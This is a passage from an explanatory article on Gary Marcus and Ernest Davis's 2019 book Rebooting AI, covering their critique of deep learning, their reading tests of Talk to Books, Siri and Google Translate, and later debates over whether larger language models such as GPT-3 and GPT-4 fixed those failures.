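# Rebooting AI (2019): Marcus and Davis on common sense, hybrid systems and AI we can trust

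## What is Rebooting AI, and what does it argue?

*Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* is a book about the limits of artificial intelligence by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Pantheon published it in September 2019. Marcus and Davis argue that the AI of their day found statistical patterns in data without understanding what the data were about, and that the field would have to change direction before anyone could trust its products. The book is aimed at general readers. It has eight chapters and an epilogue in about two hundred pages, according to the table of contents listed by the bookseller Fishpond. Chinese, Korean and Russian translations followed.

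In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, an interview from November 2019, Marcus and Davis said they wanted to give the public and journalists a clear idea of what AI could do, and to give people who run governments and companies some guidance. They also wanted AI researchers to make a "sea-change in the direction of research".

### The authors

Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. His early research was on how children learn grammar, including why they say "goed" and "breaked". In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that the mind needs machinery for handling rules and symbols as well as networks that learn from examples. He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning firm that he sold to Uber in 2016, according to The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*. When *Rebooting AI* came out, he was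 chief executive of Robust.AI, a robotics start-up, according to his publisher Penguin Random House's biography of him.

That gave Marcus a commercial interest in the argument. A company trying to build more dependable robots benefits if customers and investors believe the dominant method cannot produce them. But he had held a version of this opinion for almost two decades, so the commercial interest does not explain it.

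Davis has taught computer science at New York University since 1983. He studies commonsense reasoning, or how to write down what everybody knows about everyday things in a form a computer can reason with. His curriculum vitae lists a study of pouring liquids and a paper called "How Does a Box Work?". It lists no company, but by 2019 he had spent about thirty-five years on a line of research that he and Marcus want the field to take up again. On the book's website, they date their collaboration to 2012. Before the book, they had published together on physical reasoning in people and machines, and had written newspaper and magazine articles about AI.

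### Two ways of building AI

Rebooting AI mostly criticises one technique, the neural network, which is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by connections of varying strength. To train one to recognise cats, programmers give it labelled photographs in the form of numbers, instead of writing rules about features such as whiskers. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, and passes a result to the next units. At first the final answer is no better than a guess. The training procedure then shifts each strength a little in the direction that would have brought the answer closer to the label, and repeats this over thousands or millions of pictures.

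Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. "Deep" refers to the layers, not to depth of thought. Prospect's *The AI delusion*, a review of *Rebooting AI* and two other books, recounts that the underlying ideas are decades old but the method took off only in the 2010s.

The older approach is symbolic AI, which Marcus and Davis also call classical AI. People write facts and rules into the program as explicit symbols, and the program reasons by manipulating them. Such a program might hold the facts that George Washington died in 1799 and that nobody built an electronic computer until the twentieth century, along with a rule that people can own only what exists in their lifetime. It could then work out that Washington never owned a computer, even if it had never been given that question before. Marcus and Davis concede that this approach takes a lot of labour and that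 programmers fail to foresee many situations. In *A Phenomenological Reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's Rebooting AI*, Trujillo (2023) summarises their view that most classical systems never got beyond the laboratory prototype. Marcus and Davis therefore want a hybrid of the two approaches rather than a return to the AI of the 1970s.

Marcus and Davis argue that both kinds of program have produced only narrow AI, meaning systems that do one sort of task and do not carry the ability over to others. In a podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 25*), Marcus gave the example of AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind that had beaten the best human players on the standard 19-by-19 board. He said that to play on an 18-by-18 board, AlphaGo would need retraining over another 30 million or so games, while a human player could start playing right away.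 Superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, is at the opposite extreme from narrow AI and in 2019 existed only in forecasts and fiction.

### The AI of 2019

Marcus and Davis finalised the text in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT was released and a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model (a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next). The AI they criticised therefore differs from what most people now picture as AI.

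By 2019, programs had reached superhuman strength at Go and chess, which Marcus and Davis told InfoQ was "astonishing but basically frivolous". They thought more highly of speech transcription, photo tagging and machine translation, though translation programs still made odd mistakes. In August 2019, Google Translate turned a French sentence about having an avocado for lunch into one about having a lawyer, because *avocat* means both. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri could switch off the lights on request but could not hold much of a conversation. A few companies were testing driverless cars, and Marcus and Davis guessed that a finished product was a decade or so away.

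### Three gaps

The opening chapter, "Mind the Gap", is about why people thought AI was further along than it was. Marcus and Davis describe three gaps.

Marcus and Davis use the term "gullibility gap" for people's tendency to see a little behaviour that looks intelligent and credit the machine with far more intelligence than it has. Marcus's stock example on The Jim Rutt Show was ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords. A user who typed that he was having trouble with his girlfriend might get a reply asking him to talk about his family. The program did not understand what a girlfriend or a family was, yet some users felt they were talking to a therapist.

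The next is the illusory progress gap, where people mistake progress on an easy part of a problem for progress on the whole. In early 2018 Microsoft announced that its AI could answer questions about a document as well as a person, and *Newsweek* told readers that robots now read better than humans and that millions of jobs were at risk. *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, an essay by Marcus adapted from the book, explains that the system only had to find the words in a passage that answered a question, and the answer was always there. Marcus made up a story in which a boy points out a cat to a girl called Chloe, who goes to pet it. A system like Microsoft's could say who had gone for a walk, because the story names them, but it could not say whether Chloe saw the cat, which the story never states and any child would know. The essay reports no trial of Microsoft's system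 on this story and bases its conclusion on how the reading test worked. The conclusion is still fair, because a program that can only highlight text in a passage cannot answer yes.

The remaining one is the robustness gap, in which developers get a system to work most of the time and assume that the rest will follow or does not matter. Whether it matters depends on the job. In the extract printed in The Economist, Marcus and Davis accept that software for tagging friends in photographs can be right 90 per cent of the time and do no harm, but police looking for suspects in surveillance pictures need something much better.

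Marcus made the same point about driverless cars on the podcast, but was less careful with the numbers. He said the best cars of the time needed human intervention about once every 10,000 miles, and compared this with roughly one death per hundred million miles for human drivers. Many interventions would not have prevented a crash, let alone a death, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. He argued more soundly that ten million miles without a death proves almost nothing, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would expect only a tenth of a death over that distance.

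Even if all of this is true, deep learning could still succeed eventually, because a technology can attract overexcited headlines and later work. So Marcus and Davis make three further claims to show that the field was taking the wrong approach.

### Three claims

Marcus and Davis claim that the AI systems of the time did not understand, in the specific sense that they did not build cognitive models. A cognitive model is an internal representation like the one a person forms when following a story. The person keeps track of who is in the story, where they are, how they are related and what happens to them, and uses this to make sense of the next sentence.

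Marcus and Davis gathered most of their evidence by putting questions to machines. For *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, a *New York Times* article timed to the book (Marcus and Davis, 2019), they asked Google whether George Washington owned a computer. None of the first ten results had the answer, and the top one was a story about a computerised portrait of his wife. Marcus later gave GPT-2 a passage about a water bottle that breaks so that all the water comes out, and asked it to fill in how much was left. It produced two hundred gallons one time and a few drops of beer another.

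A handful of prompts like these can show that a system lacks reliable knowledge of water bottles. They show less about what goes on inside it, which was already a subject of sharp disagreement. By Marcus's account, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, cited Google Translate as a neural network that plainly did understand, because he took good translation as a sign of understanding. Marcus answered that it could translate a scene from *Harry Potter* but not answer a question about what had happened in it. He wanted evidence of a model behind the translation.

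The second claim is that more data and more computing power, applied in the same way, would not produce understanding. In the *Times* article, Marcus and Davis wrote that AI needed "to try to do something completely different". According to MIT Technology Review's summary, they think the faults are inherent to deep learning, so engineers cannot fix them one at a time.

Marcus and Davis argue that a network trained on examples does well when it has an enormous number of them and new cases resemble them, but that cases unlike them keep arising. A car trained in one city may drive badly in another, and a program that has learned to read black letters on white may struggle with white letters on black. More examples cover more cases, but they think examples never give the system the concepts, such as time, space and cause, that it needs to handle unfamiliar ones. They wanted machines to have those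 concepts built in from the start.

This is the boldest of the claims, and the one that later events could most easily undermine. It would be weakened if networks of the same general kind, simply by growing larger, began to do what Marcus and Davis said required something different. The claim does not mean that machines can never think. Marcus told The Economist that no physical law rules out machines with minds as powerful as ours, or more powerful.

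Lastly, Marcus and Davis claim that understanding would make machines reliable and safe. In the book, they write that machines with common sense are "far more likely to be reliable" than machines that run on statistics alone, but they treat common sense as one ingredient alongside good engineering, human values and laws. They go further in the *Times* article, where they look forward to machines that understand the world so well "that we need not fear their operation". They expect worries such as Nick Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paper clips to fade.

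The stronger form is much harder to defend. One can also doubt the link between understanding and reliability because many reliable things understand nothing. Marcus himself, criticizing a neural network that got at most three quarters of its math problems right, remarked that a calculator gets them all right. He would presumably reply that a calculator can be reliable without understanding because it handles so few kinds of situations, whereas a household robot must handle many.

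### What worried the authors most

People often summarise the book as a warning about bad AI in important jobs. Prospect correctly reports that Marcus and Davis see the danger in the thoughtless use of inadequate systems, not in a robot takeover. *Should we be worried about the prospect of AI superintelligence* quotes a passage in which they observe that robots still struggle with doorknobs, and compare fear of superintelligence to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when better hygiene would have done more good.

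But when InfoQ asked Marcus and Davis for their main concerns, they said their largest was that AI's great potential to benefit people would go unrealised. The public might be frightened by the dangers and then discouraged by the failures, and researchers, "fixated on the short-term successes of machine learning", might never explore approaches that would take longer but achieve more. Their other concerns were misuse by criminals, terrorists, armies and authoritarian governments, people's readiness to trust AI too much, and bias, such as that of an Amazon recruitment program that marked down women.

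The book makes a similar point in its chapter on trust. Marcus and Davis's biggest fear is that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp", as quoted in PrometheusRoot's *Rebooting AI*, an unsigned online summary.

This ranking makes better sense of the book than the usual summary does. Marcus and Davis wanted machines to become much more capable, including robots that could look after the old and the disabled and programs that could read and understand the whole web. If their chief worry had been harm from unreliable machines, they might have been content to keep those machines out of hospitals and police stations. Their warning that the public may lose heart is somewhat awkward in a book so full of failures. They would probably answer that people who had never believed the headlines would have less to be disappointed about.

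## What went wrong when the authors asked machines to read?

Most of the book's evidence that AI lacked understanding is in its fourth chapter, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* Davis has posted the chapter's May 2019 page proofs online. Marcus and Davis chose reading because so much knowledge is in text that computers could store and search but not use. They write that about seven thousand medical papers appear every day, more than any doctor can keep up with. They tested products that were already on the market or free online.

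### Talk to Books

In early 2018 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor working at Google, announced a program called Talk to Books. The news site Quartz wrote that the program would answer any question by reading thousands of books. Google had indexed the sentences in 100,000 books and converted each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers meant to encode its meaning. When someone typed a question, the program fetched the twenty sentences whose vectors were most similar to the question's.

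Marcus and Davis asked it, "Who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver?" Six of the twenty answers correctly named Judas. Nine were about Micah the Ephraimite, a far more obscure figure from the Book of Judges. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", Judas appeared in only 10 per cent of the answers, and the top result was a remark that nobody knows who Jingwan's teacher was. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", Judas appeared in none of the answers.

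Anybody who knows the story would give the same answer to all three questions, so whatever the vectors captured depended heavily on the choice of words. Wired's extract from the chapter shows the same decline but gives lower counts for the same wordings (three answers, then one, then none), perhaps because Marcus and Davis repeated the test on another day.

Talk to Books failed on other questions because no single sentence contained the answer. A person can find the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980, William Brennan, in a couple of minutes by looking up a list of justices and comparing their ages. Talk to Books could not find him because none of its books stated the fact explicitly. It also produced no list of the seven Horcruxes in *Harry Potter* (the objects in which the villain hides pieces of his soul). When Marcus and Davis asked where Harry met Hermione Granger, none of the twenty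 answers came from the first *Harry Potter* novel, and none named a place.

These questions fairly test what Quartz promised, but they are a harsh test of the tool Google built. A search tool that mentions Judas in six of its twenty results is still somewhat useful to a person who can pick him out. Marcus and Davis accept this about Google's main search engine, which they call amazingly powerful. It works without reading because it only has to find documents on roughly the right topic, which the user can then read to find the answer.

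### The lost wallet

To show what reading involves, Marcus and Davis use a passage from *Farmer Boy*, a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet in the street, and his father guesses that it belongs to a Mr. Thompson. Almanzo finds Mr. Thompson in a shop and asks whether he has lost a wallet. Mr. Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it. He snatches the wallet, counts the money twice and announces with relief that the boy has not stolen any.

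Wilder does not explain why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket, so a reader has to work it out. Mr. Thompson assumes that his wallet is in his pocket until Almanzo's question makes him realise that it might not be. He badly wants to check, because the wallet has money in it and he cares about money. People can often feel from the outside whether a pocket has something in it, so he slaps his. The wallet is not there, and he concludes that he has lost it.

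Every step depends on some fact about people or objects that Wilder left out because she could count on readers to supply it. Readers also adjust those facts to the circumstances. They accept that a man could drop his wallet without noticing, but they would be surprised if he didn't notice someone taking it at knifepoint.

Marcus and Davis list four more questions of this kind, including what Almanzo means by "this" and "it" when he asks "Is this it?" They assert that no AI yet built could reliably answer them. They report only one trial, in a footnote. On 16 November 2018, they gave the passage to the leading model then available on the website of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation, and asked it four different and mostly easier questions. The model correctly answered two, about how much money was in the pocketbook and who owned it. Asked what was in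 the pocketbook, it answered "counted the money", and asked who found it, it named Mr. Thompson instead of Almanzo.

Four questions about one passage are a tiny sample, and Marcus and Davis do not report asking any machine the question about the pocket. Still, the wrong answers are informative. Who found the wallet is about the most basic fact in the story. "Counted the money" is the wrong sort of answer, a phrase that comes a few words after "pocketbook" in the text. It looks like the output of a program that picks likely phrases and has no cognitive model of a boy, a man and a wallet.

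### "Not McDonald's"

Voice assistants and answer engines had similar trouble. In a screenshot sent to Marcus, someone asked Siri for the nearest fast food restaurant that was not McDonald's, and Siri listed three McDonald's restaurants. WolframAlpha, a question-answering site with large built-in databases, could say when the singer Ella Fitzgerald was born and died. But it answered "No" when asked whether she was alive in 1960, because it interpreted the question as whether she was alive now. It could also calculate the volume of a twenty-sided solid "with edge length of 2.3 meters", but not of one "whose edges are 2.3 meters long".

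The chapter's best test is of Google Translate. In August 2018, Marcus and Davis typed in "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays" and asked for a French version. French uses *travaille* for a person who works and *fonctionne* for a machine that works. Google Translate used *fonctionne*, as if the sentence were about a telephone that works on Sundays. By March 2019 it translated the sentence correctly, but the mistake came back when they left off the full stop, put the sentence in parentheses, or changed "electrician" to "engineer".

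A translation that is right with a full stop but wrong without it is much more informative than a single wrong translation, which could be bad luck. The full stop doesn't affect who works on Sundays, so the program had evidently not worked out which noun went with which verb, which is part of what linguists call compositionality. The Judas questions are also good evidence because Marcus and Davis made a change that should have had no effect but had a large one.

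All of these are spot tests, meaning a few informal questions with no fixed sample or scoring rule. One failure is enough to refute the claim that a program can answer any question. But Marcus and Davis chose the examples and presumably printed the most telling ones, so readers can't tell from them whether Google Translate, for example, gets one sentence in five wrong or one in five thousand.

Products also change, as the electrician sentence shows. Marcus and Davis acknowledge this, but the individual failures matter less to the book than their prediction that the general problems will persist "so long as the basic nature of the algorithm remains the same".

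### A benchmark for reading

The systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba that set off the 2018 headlines had done well on a large benchmark, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), but had not faced spot tests. SQuAD has 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each question goes with one paragraph, and the answer is always a run of words in that paragraph. The usual score, F1, measures how much the wording of the program's answer overlaps with the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match. By mid-2017 the best program scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2.

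A benchmark like this gives an error rate, which a spot test cannot, but it does not show how a program arrives at its answers. If a question asks for a quarterback's name, a program may get it right by finding a name close to words in the paragraph that also appear in the question.

To find out whether programs were doing this, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. Their software changed some of the question's words, for example swapping one name for another or an adjective for its opposite. It then made up a false answer of the right type and combined it with the altered question to form a statement. Paid workers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

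A strong model was asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph made clear that it was John Elway, and the model answered correctly. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

Across sixteen published models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. That figure somewhat exaggerates the weakness, because the software had up to five sentences to choose from and used whichever lowered the model's score most. When it added one of these sentences at random, the models still averaged only about 47. People's average on the same version fell from 92.6 to 89.2. On four of the models, Jia and Liang also added ten-word strings of gibberish, which brought the average down to 6.7.

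Jia and Liang's test is better evidence than anything in chapter 4. They used a thousand randomly sampled questions, tested many models and compared them with people. They reached the same diagnosis as Marcus and Davis, that the models could not tell a sentence that answered the question from one that merely shared words with it. But their test came before the Microsoft and Alibaba results, so it cannot show how those systems would have done.

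### GPT-2 and GPT-3

After the book came out, Marcus and Davis tested large language models in the same way. In January 2020 Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in the online magazine The Gradient. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million websites, without building in any grammar or facts.

Marcus was impressed that GPT-2 wrote fluently, kept to a topic and coped with typing errors. When he typed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", it continued with "Greek", and it also gave sensible languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Then he tried five places that people write about less, and GPT-2 answered correctly only for Figueres, in Spain. It gave "Creole" for Mykonos and "English" for Hamburg.

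GPT-2 did worse when it had to keep track of things. It gave five as the total of two trophies and one more, and 24 as the number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each. Marcus three times ran a prompt about which language a man from Delphi most likely speaks, and got Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. On Marcus's small pilot benchmark, GPT-2 was right about 20.6 per cent of the time.

The essay was partly an answer to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only a component of understanding. Readers work out what has happened, and they constantly understand words they did not predict. That is a good point about people, but it does not refute Sutskever, whose claim was about perfect prediction. A perfect predictor would always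 follow the sentence about the trophies with the right number, three, and GPT-2 was nowhere near doing that.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion adjustable connection strengths, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access to it, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their questions for them. Marcus and Davis published the results as *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review in August 2020.

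In one prompt given to GPT-3, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. In a third, a lawyer due in court has stained trousers. In GPT-3's continuation, the lawyer wears a bathing suit to court.

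When Marcus and Davis presented the juice story as one of a set of two-choice questions about whether mixtures were dangerous, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They acknowledged that an optimist would conclude that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along and that the first wording had confused it, but said this doesn't help a user, who cannot know in advance which wording will work.

That answer is convincing about trust, but less convincing as evidence that GPT-3 had no idea what grape juice was, because the original prompt was not a question. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and a story in which someone cannot smell a drink and swallows it anyway does sound like a story about poison.

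### Does size fix the mistakes?

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retried these failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* reports that it got between five and seven right of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked. He gave it four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. In the newer model's answers, the table fitted through the doorway with its legs removed and the juice drinker survived, but Marcus's emptied water bottle still held a third of a litre.

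Alexander saw this as a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus shows that it fails at something trivial and says that the task needs real intelligence, and a year or two later a bigger model of the same kind does the task. The critics then find slightly harder tasks. He added that Marcus could still be right, because someone could patch the ELIZA chatbot complaint by complaint without giving it anything like human intelligence. But he argued that none of the published failures had shown what these models supposedly could never have.

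Marcus replied the next day, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that the models had improved but with "zero qualitative change". He said they still lacked cognitive models of the world, and that bigger models merely had more text to match against. He compared his and Davis's method to a game of twenty questions, which could give them only "a pretty good hunch". They had managed only about 150 trials on GPT-3, and published them all.

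Davis pointed out that Alexander had rerun only the questions that the older models got wrong, so he could see improvements but not new mistakes. If a program gets each question right half the time, at random, and someone reruns only its failures, it will get about half of them right and seem to have improved when it hasn't. This is a serious problem with models whose answers vary from one run to the next. When Davis tested the newer model on the whole set of questions, he found fewer wild answers and some corrected ones, but also some new mistakes, and a much smaller gain than Alexander's six questions had suggested.

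Davis's objection weakens Alexander's figures but does little to support the claim that scale could not solve the problem. Marcus himself agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2. In his rejoinder, *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander asked why the improvement should stop before it reached human level. He had put the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right against GPT-3's 63 per cent. She had the same mental abilities as an adult in a weaker form, and Alexander suspected that the same was true of GPT-3. One child is too small a sample to establish this, but the comparison shows where the two men disagree. Marcus takes a ridiculous mistake as a sign of a missing component, while Alexander thinks it can equally be a sign of a weak one, so a list of mistakes is consistent with both views.

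In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus reasonably complained that Alexander had wrongly attributed the word "prove" to him. But Marcus had also offered to bet that within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, the next model, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Marcus could hardly lose, since people make plenty of mistakes too and the bet didn't specify a failure rate.

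GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and, according to the forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, correctly answered all fifteen of the problems Alexander had quoted. One reader objected that the examples were famous by then and that OpenAI had probably trained the model on them. The post's author had reworded a couple, and GPT-4 did just as well. Another reader pointed out that the answers on the web were mostly GPT-3's wrong ones, which would not obviously teach a model the right ones. The most useful comment came from a third reader, who said that if some class of problems really will stay hard for these models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that they keep failing.

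### Whole novels

Reading a long book was a natural candidate for that benchmark. Marcus and Davis had said that a real reading machine would combine information from many places, as a reader does when listing the Horcruxes in Harry Potter, and novels require a lot of this. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve large language models with 1,124 questions about 103 novels in English and Chinese. The English books averaged more than 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

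Du and colleagues had a model write the questions with the help of each novel's Wikipedia or Baidu Baike page. To keep models from answering from memory, they put every question to four leading models without the book and threw out any that at least one model got right. The remaining questions do depend on reading, since no model scored above 11.7 per cent without the books. Du and colleagues checked a hundred questions by hand and found 95 fully correct, so even a perfect reader would lose a few points.

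They gave the models access to the novels in three ways, and the simplest resembles Talk to Books. Their software cut each novel into short passages, turned them into vectors and gave the model the three most similar to the question. With this method, every model scored between 43.5 and 52.3 per cent. The weak and strong models did about equally well because none could answer from the wrong passages. When the models could search again, up to eight times, the best score rose to 64.8 per cent.

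Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of all, scoring 79.6 per cent when it received the whole novel at once. Its accuracy held steady as the books got longer, while accuracy declined for the other models that could take in a whole long novel. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and companies have released several generations since then, so 79.6 per cent is better read as a minimum for what AI can do now than as a current score.

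Marcus and Davis ended their survey of 2019's products by calling computers "functionally illiterate". That description no longer fits a machine that can take in a long novel and answer four out of five questions about it, although a reader who gets one in five wrong is not yet reliable. The questions also differ from the one about Mr. Thompson's pocket. Du and colleagues wanted objective answers that they could check, and built the questions from material such as plot summaries. A high score is therefore better evidence that a machine can piece together a plot than that it can see why a character made a small gesture.

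### The bet with Miles Brundage

Reliable reading is one of ten tasks in a public bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

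The second task is to read new mainstream novels, without looking at reviews, and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motivation, "going beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people". This extends the *Farmer Boy* test to a whole book. Other tasks include following a new film and writing legal briefs with no invented cases. The four hardest are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI manages all the rest, Brundage needs at least two of those four, so Marcus could still win the bet if AI passes the reading task.

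At an early stage, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, and they gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. A related forecast on the site gave a 99 per cent chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He has an obvious interest in that count, and he did not go through the tasks one by one. The bet's terms are more generous to AI than his remark suggests. The judges are to ask whether a task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, and not to mark AI down because nobody has tried it. The decision on novels will probably depend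 on the word "reliably". Gemini 2.5 Pro, already more than a year old when Marcus wrote, would fail that requirement. 
Settling the matter for its successors would require testing them on novels published after their training ended, with questions about what the novelists left unsaid.

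## Why did the authors think neural networks could not understand a text?

Marcus and Davis thought mistakes like the one about the electrician followed from the way neural networks work, and so would keep happening. They give four reasons in chapter 4 of Rebooting AI.

One reason is compositionality, the way a sentence's meaning depends on what its words mean and how they are joined. In "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth," the number and the unit make up a length, and that length is the distance between the two bodies. Marcus and Davis write that deep learning has no direct way to combine meanings like this. A network may learn that dogs have tails and legs, but only as loose features, with no structure that makes the tail a part of the dog.

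Networks also lack a good way to bring in background knowledge. A program that labels photographs can work in isolation, since only the label matters. But almost every sentence depends on facts that the writer left out, as the story of the lost wallet does. Marcus and Davis saw no direct way for a network to represent such facts, let alone reason with them.

*Rebooting AI* also distinguishes labelling from reading. A network turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the word "cat", or *je mange une pomme* into "I eat an apple". It can translate the sentence by matching *je* with "I" and *pomme* with "apple", without knowing what an apple is. Someone reading the wallet story builds a cognitive model of it step by step, and can then use that model to answer questions, translate the story or make fun of it.

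Finally, deep learning does without lists, which ordinary programs have used for over fifty years. Lists make the word "not" easy to handle. To find the fast food restaurants in a neighbourhood that are not McDonald's, a program can list them all and cross out any that are also on a list of McDonald's branches.

### Kennedy in Berlin

After the book, Marcus and Davis gave a small example of what they thought networks were missing, in Communications of the ACM's *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*. A classical program might store two facts about President Kennedy's famous trip:

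visited(Kennedy, Berlin, June 1963)

part-of(Berlin, Germany)

They call it trivial to infer from these that Kennedy visited Germany. The program needs a rule such as this one:

If visited(x, y, t) and part-of(y, z), then visited(x, z, t).

The letters are variables, and each can stand for anything, as long as it stands for the same thing throughout. If x is Kennedy, y is Berlin, z is Germany and t is June 1963, both conditions match stored facts, so the program can add visited(Kennedy, Germany, June 1963). The rule works just as well for a traveller and a town that are new to the program.

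According to Marcus and Davis, a network has nothing that stands for either fact. Its vectors capture roughly what is going on, and Marcus and Davis think reasoning goes wrong when facts are represented imprecisely.

The example also suggests how much work it takes to write such facts. The second fact has no date, and in June 1963 there were two German states and a divided Berlin, so somebody has to notice this and write more facts. Small changes in wording also cause problems. In Marcus and Davis's example, a hand-written template that recognises "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth" will miss "The moon orbits the earth at a distance of 240,000 miles".

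### Why a search for "not McDonald's" can find McDonald's

The trouble with "not" is easiest to see in a program that, like Talk to Books, looks for the vector most similar to the query's. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top part multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom part multiplies the vectors' lengths, and each length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors with nothing in common score 0.

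Suppose each vector has three numbers, for how strongly a text is associated with fast food, with McDonald's and with Wendy's. These values are invented:

| Text | Vector | Length | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fast food restaurant that is not McDonald's" | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | |
| McDonald's | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Wendy's | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | 12/25 = 0.48 |

McDonald's scores higher because the query mentions it. Giving "not" its own number doesn't change the ranking. If that number is 12 for the query and 0 for both restaurants, the query's length rises to 13 and the scores fall to 0.37 and 0.18, but McDonald's is still ahead.

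A program that uses lists starts with {McDonald's, Wendy's, Burger King}, removes {McDonald's} and is left with {Wendy's, Burger King}. It can return a McDonald's only if somebody left a branch off the list of McDonald's restaurants.

This is a good argument against relying on similarity alone, but a weaker one against neural networks, because a network can change vectors as well as compare them. If its layers turned the query's 4 into −4 whenever "not" came before "McDonald's", then McDonald's would score 0 and Wendy's would still score 0.48. Such a network is mathematically possible, so the question is whether training on examples would ever produce one.

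Siri's list of three McDonald's restaurants doesn't explain why Marcus and Davis thought neural networks could not understand a text, because Siri was not simply a neural network. In the Communications of the ACM article, they themselves put it among the systems that combine many different kinds of processes.

### Not yet, or never?

Marcus and Davis claim in the chapter that the networks of 2018 lacked these abilities. They also make the stronger claim that networks trained on examples cannot acquire them, and they do not clearly separate the two.

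Several passages support only the modest claim that existing AI could not understand a text. Marcus and Davis write that "no current AI system" could do what a reader does with the wallet story, and that a full treatment of "not" was "way outside the scope of current approaches". They also say that the field had "so far" been stuck between deep learning, which was good at learning but poor at compositionality, and classical AI, which was good at compositionality but poor at learning.

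Marcus and Davis make stronger claims in other passages. "Deep learning is not going to solve this problem", they write about reading in general. They say Google Translate never builds a cognitive model of a story "because it can't", and that it is "not even part of the paradigm" to ask a deep learning system what would have happened if Mr. Thompson had felt a bulge in his pocket. Working out who "she" is in a sentence about an unanswered phone call is, they write, the sort of problem deep learning "can't even begin to tackle".

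The modest claim was correct, as far as anyone could tell from the products of the time, but it doesn't show that the field had to change direction. The book's larger argument depends on the strong claim, which the chapter supports poorly. Marcus and Davis keep saying that networks have no *direct* way to combine meanings or represent knowledge. They would also have to show that a network could not learn an indirect way. It might learn one if it could not predict its training examples otherwise.

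### Learning to jump

When the book appeared, the best evidence for the strong claim was an experiment with a tiny artificial language. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained networks to turn commands such as "jump twice" or "walk around left" into sequences of actions. The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. They tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading technique in machine translation.

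After training on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the remaining ones right. One network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands still got about 93 per cent right.

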